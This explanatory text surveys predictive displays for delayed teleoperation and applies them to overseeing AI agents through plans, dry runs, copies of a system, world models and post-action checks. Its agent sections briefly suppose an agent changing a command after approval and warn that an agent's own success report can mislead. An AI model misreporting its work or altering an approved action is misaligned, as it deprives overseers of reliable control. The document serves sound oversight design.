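
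1. The operator moves the control. The command goes to the vehicle and, at the same moment, to a computer model of the vehicle at the operator's station.
2. The model works out the result, and the computer immediately draws the vehicle's outline in its new position over the delayed picture.
3. The real vehicle receives the command 2 seconds later and carries it out.
4. News of the movement reaches the operator after another 2 seconds. If the model was right, the vehicle's reported position now matches where the outline was 4 seconds earlier.
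5. If the two differ, the computer starts its next prediction from the reported position, and it can also adjust the model.

For a vehicle that travels at exactly the speed the operator orders, the predicted position is

*x*predicted = *x*picture + ∫ *u*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − *T* to *s* = *t*

where *x*picture is the position in the latest picture, *u*(*s*) is the speed ordered at time *s*, *t* is the present and *T* is the round-trip delay. In other words, the computer adds up all the movement that the operator has ordered but not yet seen. At a steady 0.5 metres per second, this comes to 2 metres. If the operator ordered a stop 3 seconds ago, only half a metre is left to add. After 4 seconds without movement, the outline and the picture should coincide, which gives the operator a simple way to check the model.

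Each new picture resets the starting point, so the model only has to be accurate over a single delay. If it overestimates the speed by 10 percent, the outline is 20 centimetres too far ahead, however long the drive lasts. When Mars is at its closest, the delay is 376 seconds, and the same error would put the outline almost 19 metres too far ahead. Prediction is therefore better suited to delays of seconds than of minutes.

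The computer can also use the mismatch to improve its model. Suppose the vehicle covers only 1.6 metres in 4 seconds instead of the predicted 2. The computer could attribute the shortfall to an opposing current of 0.1 metres per second and allow for it in the next prediction. But a weak motor would produce the same mismatch. The two explanations lead to different predictions once the vehicle turns round, because the current would then speed it up.

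### Verplank's undersea vehicle

Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* traces predictive displays to the control of submarines. NASA considered them for unmanned lunar rovers in the 1960s but sent astronauts instead. Verplank, Sheridan's co-author on the ten-level scale of automation, proposed a predictive display for a submersible that communicates by sound.

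Verplank assumed that signals take 1 second each way, that the channel carries 10,000 bits per second and that a coarse picture takes 80,000 bits, so a new picture could arrive only every 8 seconds. The total delay, including the time to send the picture and the operator's response, is 10 seconds when a picture first appears and 18 seconds by the time the next one replaces it. The model has to predict the vehicle's motion over this whole delay unless beacons supply its position separately.

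Verplank tested the display in a simulation. The computer drew a random landscape in perspective and updated the view every 8 seconds. The operator used a joystick to follow two straight ridges, while a moving square showed the vehicle's predicted position. The simulated vehicle stayed at a constant height, responded directly to the joystick and was not affected by currents, so the prediction was unlikely to be wrong.

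Without the predictor, the operator could keep track of a ridge only at extremely slow speed. Covering one ridge, which was half of the course, took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the predictor, the vehicle could move almost continuously, and a typical run covered the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures. These are sample runs for one set of delays, and Verplank called the results preliminary at best. Still, the large difference suggests that prediction can make a nearly impossible task manageable if the model is good.

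The predictor caused some confusion, because the next picture would come from a place the vehicle had already left. Verplank added a stationary marker to show that place, with dotted lines for the camera's field of view. The best strategy was to keep the vehicle inside that field, because the moving square disappeared if it went out of view.

Verplank also found an advantage in sending a picture only when the operator asked for one. When pictures arrive every 8 seconds, a short move that begins as one arrives doesn't appear in the next, because the camera took that picture before the move, so the operator has to wait for the one after it. With pictures on request, the operator took about the same total time but needed only a third to a half as many pictures. The operator drove faster, then waited 10 seconds for each picture. This was move-and-wait again, but the predictor let the operator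 make larger moves. Verplank recommended pictures on request for precise positioning and regular pictures for continuous travel.

### Overlays for robot arms

The MIT laboratory also developed predictive displays for manipulators. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a display in which a computer draws the arm as a set of lines over the delayed video. The operator can see where a move will end and is therefore more confident about completing it before stopping for feedback, which saves several move-and-wait cycles.

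Reports differ on how much time the overlay saved. Sheridan says that, with delays of 1 to 3 seconds, it reliably reduced completion times by 50 to 150 percent. A completion time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so he may mean that tasks took 50 to 150 percent longer without the overlay, in which case it cut the time by between a third and three-fifths. *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, a later paper on lunar rovers by Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, credits Mark Noyes and Sheridan's 1984 work with an improvement of more than 70 percent on simple manipulation tasks.

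Ferrell's equation gives a rough idea of how large a time saving is plausible. With a 3-second delay, the ten-second job with six waits takes 29.2 seconds. If the overlay reduces the waits to two, the job takes 16.4 seconds, a saving of 44 percent. Removing every wait would save only 66 percent. A larger saving is possible only in jobs where waiting takes up more of the time, as it did in Black's experiment.

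Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, replaced the line drawing with a detailed graphic model of the arm. The operator moved this "phantom" without delay, and the real arm followed later. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom significantly improved performance during free movement when the delay was long. But for general three-dimensional work, operators seemed to need two views or a stereoscopic display. An outline over a flat picture does not solve the depth problem that Black's operators had.

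The overlay also has to match the camera's view. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy have the operator click on points of the graphic arm and on the same points in the video. The computer needs 12 numbers to convert a position in space into a position on the screen. Each pair of points provides two equations, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, so six pairs are enough. A wire-frame drawing can work better than a solid one because it doesn't hide the real arm.

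The operator can also rehearse a movement with the graphic arm before sending any commands. In the preview mode that Kim and colleagues describe, the operator records the rehearsed movement and then has the real robot play it back. A predictive display shows the result of a command already on its way, whereas a preview lets the operator discard a bad command before sending it. Kim and colleagues suggest playback for movement through free space and manual control where the robot has to touch something, because the model of the surroundings may not be accurate enough for playback there.

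### Predicting the view from a moving vehicle

A predictor can also alter the video itself. Matheson and colleagues tested such a display for lunar rovers. Their "projected" display calculates how far the rover has moved since the latest picture, then crops and stretches that picture to approximate the current view. This works well for driving straight ahead but distorts the scene in sharp turns. Their "avatar" display leaves the delayed video unchanged and adds a green outline for the rover's predicted position and white outlines for its recent path.

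Twelve students drove a real rover through an obstacle course with each display, with plain delayed video, and with undelayed video. The delay was 3 seconds. One part of the course had sharp turns, and the other had pairs of closely spaced obstacles to drive between.

Both displays significantly reduced driving times in both parts of the course. They removed at least half of the difference in median time between delayed and undelayed video. Participants also rated the work as less demanding, especially with the avatar display. But the displays did not reliably change how close the rover came to the obstacles, so the experiment shows no clear gain in safety. Everyone drove with undelayed video last, so practice may explain part of the remaining difference in times.

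Both displays assume flat ground. At 20 kilometres per hour, the designers' intended top speed, a rover covers nearly 17 metres in 3 seconds, and even a moderate slope over that distance could put the outline in the wrong place. A stretched picture also can't show a rock that was hidden when the camera took it. More elaborate predictors build a model of the scene from many earlier images and draw the view from the robot's new position, but they too can show only what appeared in an earlier image.

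### Contact, surprises and irregular delays

In *Design of Teleoperation System with a Force-Reflecting Real-time Simulator*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues measured which parts of a task the predictor speeds up. Their operators inserted a 30-millimetre-wide peg into a hole with 0.9 millimetres of clearance, working with a round-trip delay of 4 seconds.

| What the operator had | Moving above the hole | Moving close to the hole | Inserting the peg | Total |
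|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video | 68 s | 225 s | 29 s | 322 s |
| Video and predictive display | 25 s | 45 s | 35 s | 105 s |
| Video, predictive display and simulated forces | 18 s | 30 s | 33 s | 81 s |

The predictor cut the total time by two-thirds, but all of the saving came before the peg entered the hole. Insertion took about half a minute in every condition. The robot's sensor recorded large, fluctuating forces both with the predictor and with video alone. Hirata and colleagues explain that operators who can't feel contact tend to give the robot excessively large commands.

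In the last condition, the computer calculated contact forces in the simulation and applied them to the operator's hand. It used the formula for a spring,

*F* = *K* · Δ*r*

where *K* is the stiffness of the surface and Δ*r* is how far the simulated arm has pushed into it. This force comes from the local model, so it arrives without delay and avoids the instability of delayed force feedback. The computer also simulated invisible surfaces that guided the peg towards the hole. Contact forces were lowest in this condition, and every attempt succeeded. The total time was about the same with a delay of 8 seconds. The success rates came from only several trials, so the perfect score is less informative than the large difference in time.

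The spring formula also shows why contact is hard to predict. Suppose a real surface has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre and lies 2 millimetres closer than in the model. The robot would press on it with 20 newtons while the operator felt nothing. In free space, the same error would have no effect.

How accurate the overlay must be depends on the task. In *Demonstration of a high-fidelity predictive/preview display technique for telerobotic servicing in space* (1993), Kim and Bejczy positioned an arm to within about 5 millimetres with the camera zoomed in. This was accurate enough to insert a 45-centimetre tool with a permitted error of 12 millimetres, but would have been too inaccurate for the peg with 0.9 millimetres of clearance unless the robot could find the hole by touch.

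Kotoku, Takamune and colleagues had operators wrap a wire around two posts with a delay, and observed that the effects of flexible parts are difficult to estimate. A wire can bend in many ways for the same hand movement. Objects that move independently are also difficult to model, because the model receives no commands for them. Sheridan suggests that the operator could mark an object's position in several successive pictures and let the computer extrapolate its path. This should work for an object that drifts steadily, but not for one that suddenly changes course.

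A variable delay makes even a perfect model of the machine less useful. For a vehicle moving at 0.5 metres per second, a delay that may be a second longer or shorter than expected leaves its position uncertain by half a metre either way. *Effect of variable transmission delays with a prediction cue on operator performance*, a Virginia Tech study, tested 12 operators on a simplified spacecraft-docking simulation. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds and either stayed constant or varied by up to a quarter of a second, half a second or a second in each direction. Each operator made three attempts at each level of variation, both with and without an approximate predictor.

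As the delay became more variable, operators used more fuel and found the task more difficult. The predictor did not significantly help. One explanation in the study is that the task was too easy for operators to need it. Another is that they lacked confidence in a predictor that was not completely accurate. The result is consistent with both explanations, and a sample of 12 could also have missed a small benefit.

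Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviewed 30 years of research and came to a similar division of work. He concluded that predictive displays work well for free positioning, but recommended local impedance control for contact. Under impedance control, the remote robot yields to pressure like a spring instead of forcing its way to the commanded position. If it yields 1 millimetre per newton, a 5-millimetre error produces only 5 newtons of force. Sheridan also considered higher-level supervisory control an option for sufficiently predictable tasks.

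Sheridan also argued that the American space programme had mostly avoided the problem of delay by not controlling robots from the ground. He suggested that it might have made more progress at lower cost if it had controlled them from the ground despite the delay.

### Teleprogramming

Teleprogramming combines prediction with guarded moves. *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* (Paul, Lindsay and colleagues, 1993) describes a system at the University of Pennsylvania in which the operator works in a simulation of the remote site. The operator's control is a small robot arm that pushes back when the simulated hand touches a surface. The computer turns the operator's actions into short symbolic commands and sends them to the real robot.

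Suppose the operator reaches into a simulated box, touches the bottom and slides the hand to one side. The computer might send three commands:

1. Move to a point above the box.
2. Move down until contact.
3. Slide left along the bottom until contact.

The second and third commands include an expected outcome that the robot can check with its own sensors. If the bottom of the real box is 5 millimetres lower than in the simulation, the robot moves 5 millimetres further. The robot also sets its own force limits, because the simulation does not represent friction and other physical effects in detail.

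The computer has to work out what the operator meant. A hand sliding beside a wall might be following the wall or just passing it. Paul and colleagues used "synthetic fixtures", gentle forces that pull the operator's hand towards a likely line or surface. The operator can relax and let the force guide the movement along the line, but has to push harder to go elsewhere, which signals to the computer that the departure is deliberate.

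The commands contain no "if this happens, do that" instructions. Paul and colleagues argue that a programmer can't foresee every failure, especially since each corrective action can fail too. When something goes wrong, the robot stops and reports what it did and what forces it met. The operator's display flashes and returns to the point where the robot got stuck. The operator can then feel a replay of the robot's movements through the control arm, work out the cause and continue from there.

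When an action fails, the operator loses any work done in the simulation after it. Suppose a job has 100 commands of 2 seconds each, and the round-trip delay is 20 seconds. If the operator waits to see the result of every command, the job takes about 37 minutes. If the operator works ahead and nothing fails, it takes 3 minutes 40 seconds. Each failure wastes about 20 seconds of work, plus the time needed to find the cause, so two failures make little difference. But if one command in five fails, the operator loses at least 400 seconds, twice as long as the commands themselves take. Working ahead therefore depends on a model that is right most of the time.

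In the team's early tests, the operator explored a box by touch with a delay of about 3 seconds. The system could run for up to 30 minutes at a time. Thomas Lindsay's part of the project dealt with the remote robot at delays of around 20 seconds. The team later used the system to slice a thermal blanket, which required the robot to react to its surroundings more independently. The controller ran without the operator until two of its behaviours conflicted, then signalled the operator for help. These demonstrations show that the method can work on real hardware, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

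### ROTEX

ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the Space Shuttle, tested prediction together with local control in orbit. The German Aerospace Center's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* describes a small six-jointed robot mounted inside a rack. Its gripper had force and touch sensors, nine laser range finders and a pair of tiny cameras.

The design used two control loops. On board, the arm adjusted its movements using real sensor data. On the ground, a simulated arm did the same using simulated sensor data (Hirzinger, 2015, system diagram). Before the flight, *Predictive and knowledge-based telerobotic control concepts* (Hirzinger, Heindl and Landzettel, 1989) had proposed that the ground model also represent the signal delay and any moving objects, and that measurements from the spacecraft keep it up to date.

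The crew and the ground team operated the arm in four ways:

- The arm carried out a program written in advance on the ground.
- An astronaut controlled it directly, using a stereo television picture.
- An operator on the ground controlled it with the help of predictive graphics.
- An operator demonstrated a task in the simulation, including what the sensors should detect, and the real arm later used its own sensors to carry it out.

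In the last method, the real gripper uses its sensor readings to position itself instead of playing back a recorded path. For example, the operator could bring the simulated gripper to a plug so that the range finders on both sides gave the same reading. The real gripper would then adjust its position until its own readings were equal, even if the plug was slightly out of place.

The arm assembled a small structure, connected and disconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a free-floating object inside the rack. DLR attributes the success to the gripper's sensors, the robot's local autonomy and the predictive simulation. The flight showed that these worked together, but it was not designed to measure how much each contributed.

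For the floating object, a computer on the ground took the operator's place. *Telerobotics with large time delays* (Hirzinger, Landzettel and Fagerer, 1994) reports that the grasp was fully automatic. According to the website Dyna-Vision, a person first pointed the gripper so that its cameras could see the object, and automatic vision then controlled the grasp for about 11 seconds. The computer repeatedly predicted what the cameras would show, compared this with the delayed pictures and used the difference to correct its estimate of the object's motion.

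Prediction suited this task because a free-floating object moves regularly until something touches it. If the gripper had knocked the object aside, a correction from the ground would have taken up to seven seconds to arrive, more than half the time the whole grasp took.

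## Previewing an AI agent's actions

In teleoperation, an operator could rehearse a movement with a graphic robot arm and discard it before the real arm moved. Previews can give people the same chance to reject an AI agent's action before it happens, which is useful because the agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. The person reviews and approves the expected result of a command rather than the command itself. How much to trust a preview depends on its source, which may be the agent's own plan, an exact calculation of the change, a trial run in a copy of the system, or a learned model that predicts the next screen.

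### Four sources of a prediction

| Source | What the person sees | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated plan | Intended steps in ordinary language | Reading time | The commands may not do what the steps say |
| Exact computation | The lines, files or records that would change | Seconds of computing, plus reading time | Effects outside the file or database |
| Run in a copy | The finished result, which the person can try out | Building the copy and keeping it current | Anything the copy lacks, such as a live mail service |
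| Learned model | A predicted screen, or a description of it | Extra model calls for every action | Details that the model invents or leaves out |

The best-known exact computation is a file diff, which compares the old and new versions of a file and marks every line added or removed. Similarly, a database can do a dry run of a deletion by carrying it out provisionally, counting the records affected and then cancelling it. Zhu and Cai (2026) suggest in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that works by clicking on screens.

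A copy of the system can show how the system behaves after the agent's changes, which a diff cannot. It can also hold those changes until somebody has reviewed them and they can be committed. But many systems can't be copied. The shop owner can duplicate the shop's own database but not a supplier's website. A learned model could still preview actions on that website, because it needs only a screenshot and a proposed action.

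### One deletion through all four

Suppose the web shop has 20,000 customer records, and the owner tells the agent to delete the old ones, meaning customers who have not ordered for five years. The agent is about to make four mistakes. Its command uses a cut-off of two years instead of five. It also treats an empty order date as old, so it would delete people who signed up last week and have not bought anything yet. Deleting a customer would also delete that customer's invoices, which the shop needs for its accounts. A mail service would then automatically tell every deleted customer that their account has closed.

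| Mistake | Stated plan | Exact computation | Run in a copy | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years instead of five | Visible if the plan gives the figure | Visible if the list includes order dates | Visible if the owner looks up the right customers | Probably hidden |
| New customers included | Probably hidden | Visible in the list | Visible if the owner looks up a new customer | Probably hidden |
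| Invoices deleted | Probably hidden | Visible if the dry run counts every table | Visible in the accounts | Probably hidden |
| Emails sent | Probably hidden | Hidden | Visible if the copy has a test mailbox | Probably hidden |

The plan might read: "Find customers with no order in two years, delete their records, and report the number." The owner can spot the wrong cut-off in seconds. The plan leaves out the other mistakes because the agent has not detected them.

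An exact computation reveals more, but how much depends on the method. A simple search for records that match the agent's condition lists 6,300 customers but omits the invoices that would be deleted with them, because it doesn't simulate the deletion. A full dry run could report "6,300 customers and 14,000 invoices". Even then, the owner may not notice 900 new customers in such a long list unless the software groups them under "no orders yet".

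The owner can open the accounts in the copy and see that the sales figures from three years ago have shrunk. The copy must not have access to the real mail service, or the trial will send 6,300 emails. A test mailbox that catches the messages would expose the fourth mistake safely.

A learned model whose only input is the screen has no access to the records. It might correctly predict that a message box will appear with the text "Customers deleted", but any number in the box would be a guess. The model is more useful for catching a wrong click, such as "Delete all" instead of "Delete selected".

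For a deletion like this one, the owner could read the plan to check what the agent intends, then do a dry run or run the command on a copy to check what it would do.

### What people notice in a plan

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that shows the user an editable plan before it acts. The system's designers hypothesise that effort spent on the plan saves effort later and lets users contribute knowledge that the agent lacks.

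*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, three with a good initial plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

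The results for the 63 people who could only look on are especially informative, because they all judged the same unedited plans:

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
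| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 percent of people trusted a flawed plan and 87 percent trusted a good one. Few people saw the problem with the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one.

Even an expert would have struggled to predict the results from the plans. The flawed credit card plan usually worked, while the good travel plan almost always failed because the agent chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Across all groups, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. Nearly all of these runs failed because the agent got details of an action wrong or could not produce a valid action.

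Editing the plan raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to 10–13 percent. But it also damaged some good plans. In the alarm task, success fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. People who could edit plans also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in 2026. The participants' inability to tell good plans from flawed ones is more likely to remain relevant, although they had only a small bonus at stake and might read a plan more carefully if it involved their own money.

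People may review a plan better once they have seen some of it carried out. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which users can run one step of a plan, inspect its output and then change the steps that follow. Feng, Pu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary chat window that used the same underlying agent. Sixteen researchers tried both on unfinished tasks from their own projects, mostly involving searches of scientific literature.

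Users rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Users edited 28 of the 86 plan steps, and several did so in response to an earlier step's output. For example, one researcher reran a paper search to cover preferred venues and then updated the rest of the plan. The chat window had no editable plan, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of having a plan to edit from the benefit of running it in stages. The study measured users' sense of control but did not measure how many errors they caught.

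Running a step of a literature search to see its result is harmless. For the customer records, the owner could run the search step on the real records but would need to try the deletion on a copy.

### Agents that simulate before acting

Some researchers have built previews for the agent itself. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, a "world model" predicts the result of each, and the agent picks the most promising one. *R-WoM* (2025) looks several steps ahead and scores each imagined sequence.

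Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a world model on recordings of agents using Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The model first describes the change an action will cause, such as a menu opening, and then edits the current screenshot to match. They argue that agents need these previews because desktop programs have limited undo and one mistake can spoil a document.

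The predictions were only moderately accurate. GPT-5 compared the model's descriptions with descriptions of the real changes and gave them an average score of 0.69 out of 1. The text in the predicted screenshots scored 0.72. In another test, agents chose their next action based on either the real screen or the predicted description. One agent chose the same action in both cases 56 percent of the time, and another 47 percent.

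The predicted screens still helped a little:

| Agent's model | Task score without a preview | With predicted screen | With predicted screen and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.419 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4o | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.365 |

Every agent tested did worse with both the picture and the description than with the picture alone. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up.

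Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned*, tested whether near-perfect predictions would help more. They saved the state of a virtual computer, tried each of three proposed actions, recorded the real screens that followed and restored the saved state. Fewer than 1 percent of the recorded states differed from what later happened, mostly because of web page details such as advertisements. The agent worked on 360 everyday desktop tasks, with or without a written tutorial for each.

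The table gives the share of tasks completed by an agent using the Qwen3-VL-32B model, with up to 50 actions per task. Both kinds of preview looked two steps ahead:

| What the agent saw before choosing | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Future predicted in words | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real future screens | 50.6% | 57.7% |

The real screens raised success by about 3 percentage points when the agent had no tutorial but made no significant difference when it had one, perhaps because the tutorial already described what each action would do. Looking further ahead did not reliably improve the written predictions either. If each predicted step has a 90 percent chance of being right, a three-step sequence is entirely right only 73 percent of the time.

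Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. To compare three candidate actions over three steps each, the agent must make nine predictions and imagine six follow-up actions before it can act once.

The main obstacle was that the agents could not make good use of what they saw. Nguyen and colleagues used another AI model to sort 2,116 failed runs in which the agent had seen real future screens. The most common failure was misjudging whether the task was finished. The next most common was failing to recognize which future brought the task closer to completion, and agents often chose the same unsuccessful action again. All the agents came from one family of models, and none had special training in judging future screens, so other agents may do better.

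These experiments tested AI judges. People may be better at recognising a finished task, but they also need to know what a good result looks like. A summary such as "2,100 customers deleted, no invoices deleted" is much easier to judge than a screenshot of the customer page.

### Why a convincing plan can mislead

An agent's plan is a weak check on its actions because the same model produces both. If the agent wrongly treats an empty order date as a sign of an old customer, its plan and command will agree but both be wrong. A database applies the command to the actual records, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's assumption. A copy of the database is also independent unless the agent builds it, because the agent may leave out invoices it failed to identify as relevant.

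The value of a clean preview depends on how many errors it would have revealed. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the preview reveals a share *d* of errors and never raises a false alarm. If the preview looks fine, the remaining chance of an error is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If one action in ten is wrong and the plan reveals a fifth of the errors, a plan that looks good lowers the risk of error only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If a trial run reveals four-fifths of the errors, a clean run lowers the risk to about 2 percent. A clean trial run therefore justifies much more trust than a clean plan, but the owner may find a neat, confidently worded plan just as reassuring.

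A preview that reveals few errors can make oversight worse if it leads the owner to read the commands less carefully. Suppose an owner who reads the commands carefully finds half of the errors. Given a plan that reveals a fifth of all errors, the owner relaxes and finds only a fifth of the rest. The owner now catches 36 percent of the errors in total, fewer than without the plan. With a trial run that reveals four-fifths of the errors, the owner would catch 84 percent even after relaxing just as much.

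These figures are invented, and none of the studies above measured this effect directly. He and colleagues think the plans seemed trustworthy because they were clearly structured. However, everyone in their study saw a plan, so the participants may have trusted the agent from the start. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task first, so that people can judge the plan and its simulated outcome together.

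### The Perseverance drives

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran AI-written commands through a simulator before sending them to the Perseverance rover on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by AI. The demonstration used Anthropic's Claude models.

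Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude studied overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its route. Claude then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Because of the signal delay, nobody on Earth could correct the drives as they happened.

The engineers ran the commands through the "digital twin" they use every day, a virtual copy of the rover. It checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions, and looked for hazards along the route. This check was much more independent than Claude's criticism of its own plan, because the engineers had developed the simulator separately.

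The human drivers who reviewed the route then made small changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. According to JPL's article, the AI created the route without input from human route planners. That is true of the first draft but not of the final version Anthropic describes.

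Neither organisation says whether the simulator found any mistakes. Both took part in the project, and two successful drives are too few to show how often such a process would miss a hazard. The case does show that a team can put an independent simulation and a human review between an AI's commands and a machine that nobody can reach. The reviewers helped because they had different evidence. A second look at the same overhead images might not have revealed the ripples as clearly.

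NASA JPL also published an overhead picture with the planned route for 10 December in one colour and the rover's actual route in another. Comparing the two routes shows where the prediction was wrong, even when the drive succeeds.

### Comparing the prediction with the result

A predictive display for a robot can correct its errors by comparing its predictions with the delayed pictures that keep arriving. An agent's preview has no such check unless somebody arranges one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested Magentic-UI with 12 employees of a large technology firm, describes a record that links each action to a screenshot. Users have to compare this record with the plan themselves to see where the two differ.

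Software can automatically compare the predicted numbers with the actual ones. Once the owner has corrected the deletion, the dry run might predict that it will remove 2,100 customers, leave 17,900 and change no invoices. After the real deletion, the software counts again and raises an alarm if any figure differs. It should count the records themselves instead of relying on the agent's report. Zhu and Cai likewise argue that verification should use the observed state, not the model's own assessment that it succeeded.

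If an action can't be undone, the software should start comparing the result with the prediction before the action is complete. For example, the agent could delete 20 of 2,100 records, then delete the rest only if the software finds that the result matches the prediction. A wrong prediction would then affect 20 customers instead of 2,100.

The owner should also approve a fixed list of records, not a condition such as "no order for five years", because the condition could match different customers by the time the agent acts. Just before the deletion, the software can remove from the list anyone who has ordered since the preview, but it should never add anyone without asking the owner again.

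When the previewed and actual counts differ, the size of the gap can suggest a cause. If the agent deletes 2,097 customers instead of 2,100, perhaps three placed orders after the preview. If it deletes 3,000, the copy used for the preview may have been out of date, or the agent may have changed the command afterward. The owner needs to know which happened, because a newer copy would not stop an agent from changing the command.

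A log of these comparisons shows how far to trust a kind of preview, but strong evidence takes a long time to build up. If 50 previews in a row match their results, the true rate of mismatches could still be as high as about 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The log also cannot reveal a mistake in what the owner wanted. If the owner had overlooked the two-year cut-off and approved the deletion, the agent would have deleted exactly the customers the preview predicted, and the log would have recorded a match.

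## When to look and when to step in

A preview lets the owner reject an action before it happens. Once the agent is running, the owner has to decide how often to check on it and whether a problem is worth interrupting it for. Engineers first studied these decisions in people who watched banks of instruments.

### How often to look

Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, starts from the fact that the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time. An operator with several instruments has to divide attention among them in turn, and an instrument needs more looks if its reading changes quickly. If the signal contains no frequency above *W* cycles per second, the operator needs at least

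looks per second = 2*W*

This is the sampling theorem from communication engineering, which gives the lowest regular rate of readings from which someone could reconstruct the whole signal.

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, repeat this rule from Senders's earlier work, along with a formula for how long each look takes:

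*D* = *K* · log₂(*A* / *E*) + *m*

*A* is the typical size of the signal's swings, *E* is the error the operator can accept, *K* is the time needed to take in one bit, and *m* is a fixed time for moving the eyes. If the swings are eight times the acceptable error, the operator has to take in 3 bits per look. At 0.2 seconds per bit plus a fixed 0.2 seconds, each look takes 0.8 seconds. An instrument that needs one look a minute then occupies just over 1 percent of the operator's time. The operator can't keep up once the shares for all the instruments total more than 100 percent. Even below that, two instruments may need attention at the same moment, and the operator can miss an event on the one that has to wait.

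*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes the main test of the rule. Observers watched four voltmeters whose readings varied at different speeds, and pressed a button when a voltage passed a set level. Beginners scanned the meters in very different ways, and some went round them clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the rule predicts, without being aware of it. Other experiments did not find this pattern, perhaps because people with attention to spare follow conscious strategies that fit the rule less well. Senders and colleagues point out that the observers in the earlier work only had to notice large deviations, not follow the whole signal. The rule still fitted because all the signals had the same power and limits.

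A supervisor who only needs to know whether a reading has passed a limit can vary the interval. Senders and colleagues propose looking again when the chance that it has done so reaches a chosen value. After a reading *Y*, measured from the signal's average, the next look is due after τ seconds, when

ρ(τ) · *Y* + *n* · σ · √(1 − ρ(τ)²) = *L*

*L* is the limit, σ is the signal's standard deviation, *n* sets the accepted risk, and ρ(τ) is the correlation between readings τ seconds apart. Suppose the correlation falls as e^(−τ/60), the limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the accepted risk is 1 percent, which makes *n* 2.33. The operator can wait 40 seconds after an average reading but only 8 seconds after a reading halfway between the average and the limit. Similarly, it would make sense to look more often at an agent that has begun to work on customer records than at one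 searching the documentation.

### What a look costs

The 2*W* rule leaves out the cost of looking. Sheridan (1970) treated the choice of interval as a balance between that cost and the declining value of old information. In a simple form, the supervisor chooses the interval *T* that gives the highest

net value per second = (1/*T*) · [∫ *V*(*t*) d*t* − *c*], with the integral from 0 to *T*

where *V*(*t*) is the value per second of having information that is *t* seconds old, and *c* is the cost of one look.

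Suppose an operator watches a tank level whose fastest swings take two minutes. *W* is then 1/120, so Senders's rule requires one look a minute. Suppose also that a fresh reading is worth 1 cent per second, that its value falls linearly to zero over a minute, and that each look costs 7.5 cents.

| Interval between looks | Average value of information, per second | Cost of looking, per second | Net value, per second |
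|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0.875 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.375 cents |
| 30 s | 0.75 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 60 s | 0.5 cents | 0.125 cents | 0.375 cents |

The best interval is 30 seconds, half what Senders's rule gives. Readings a minute apart are enough to reconstruct the tank's history afterwards, but the operator has to act on the latest reading, which may be almost a minute old. Cheaper looks would make the best interval even shorter. If each look cost more than 30 cents, looking would not be worthwhile at any interval.

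When the value falls at a constant rate of *v* per second, the best interval between checks is √(2*c*/*v*), where *c* is the fixed penalty for each check. The square-root rule for approvals has the same form because it also balances a fixed penalty per check against a loss that grows with time. The important difference is that an agent waits for an approval but keeps working while its owner reads the record.

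People do not find the best interval between looks by themselves. In the experiment in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly varying signal, and their score combined a penalty for looking with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

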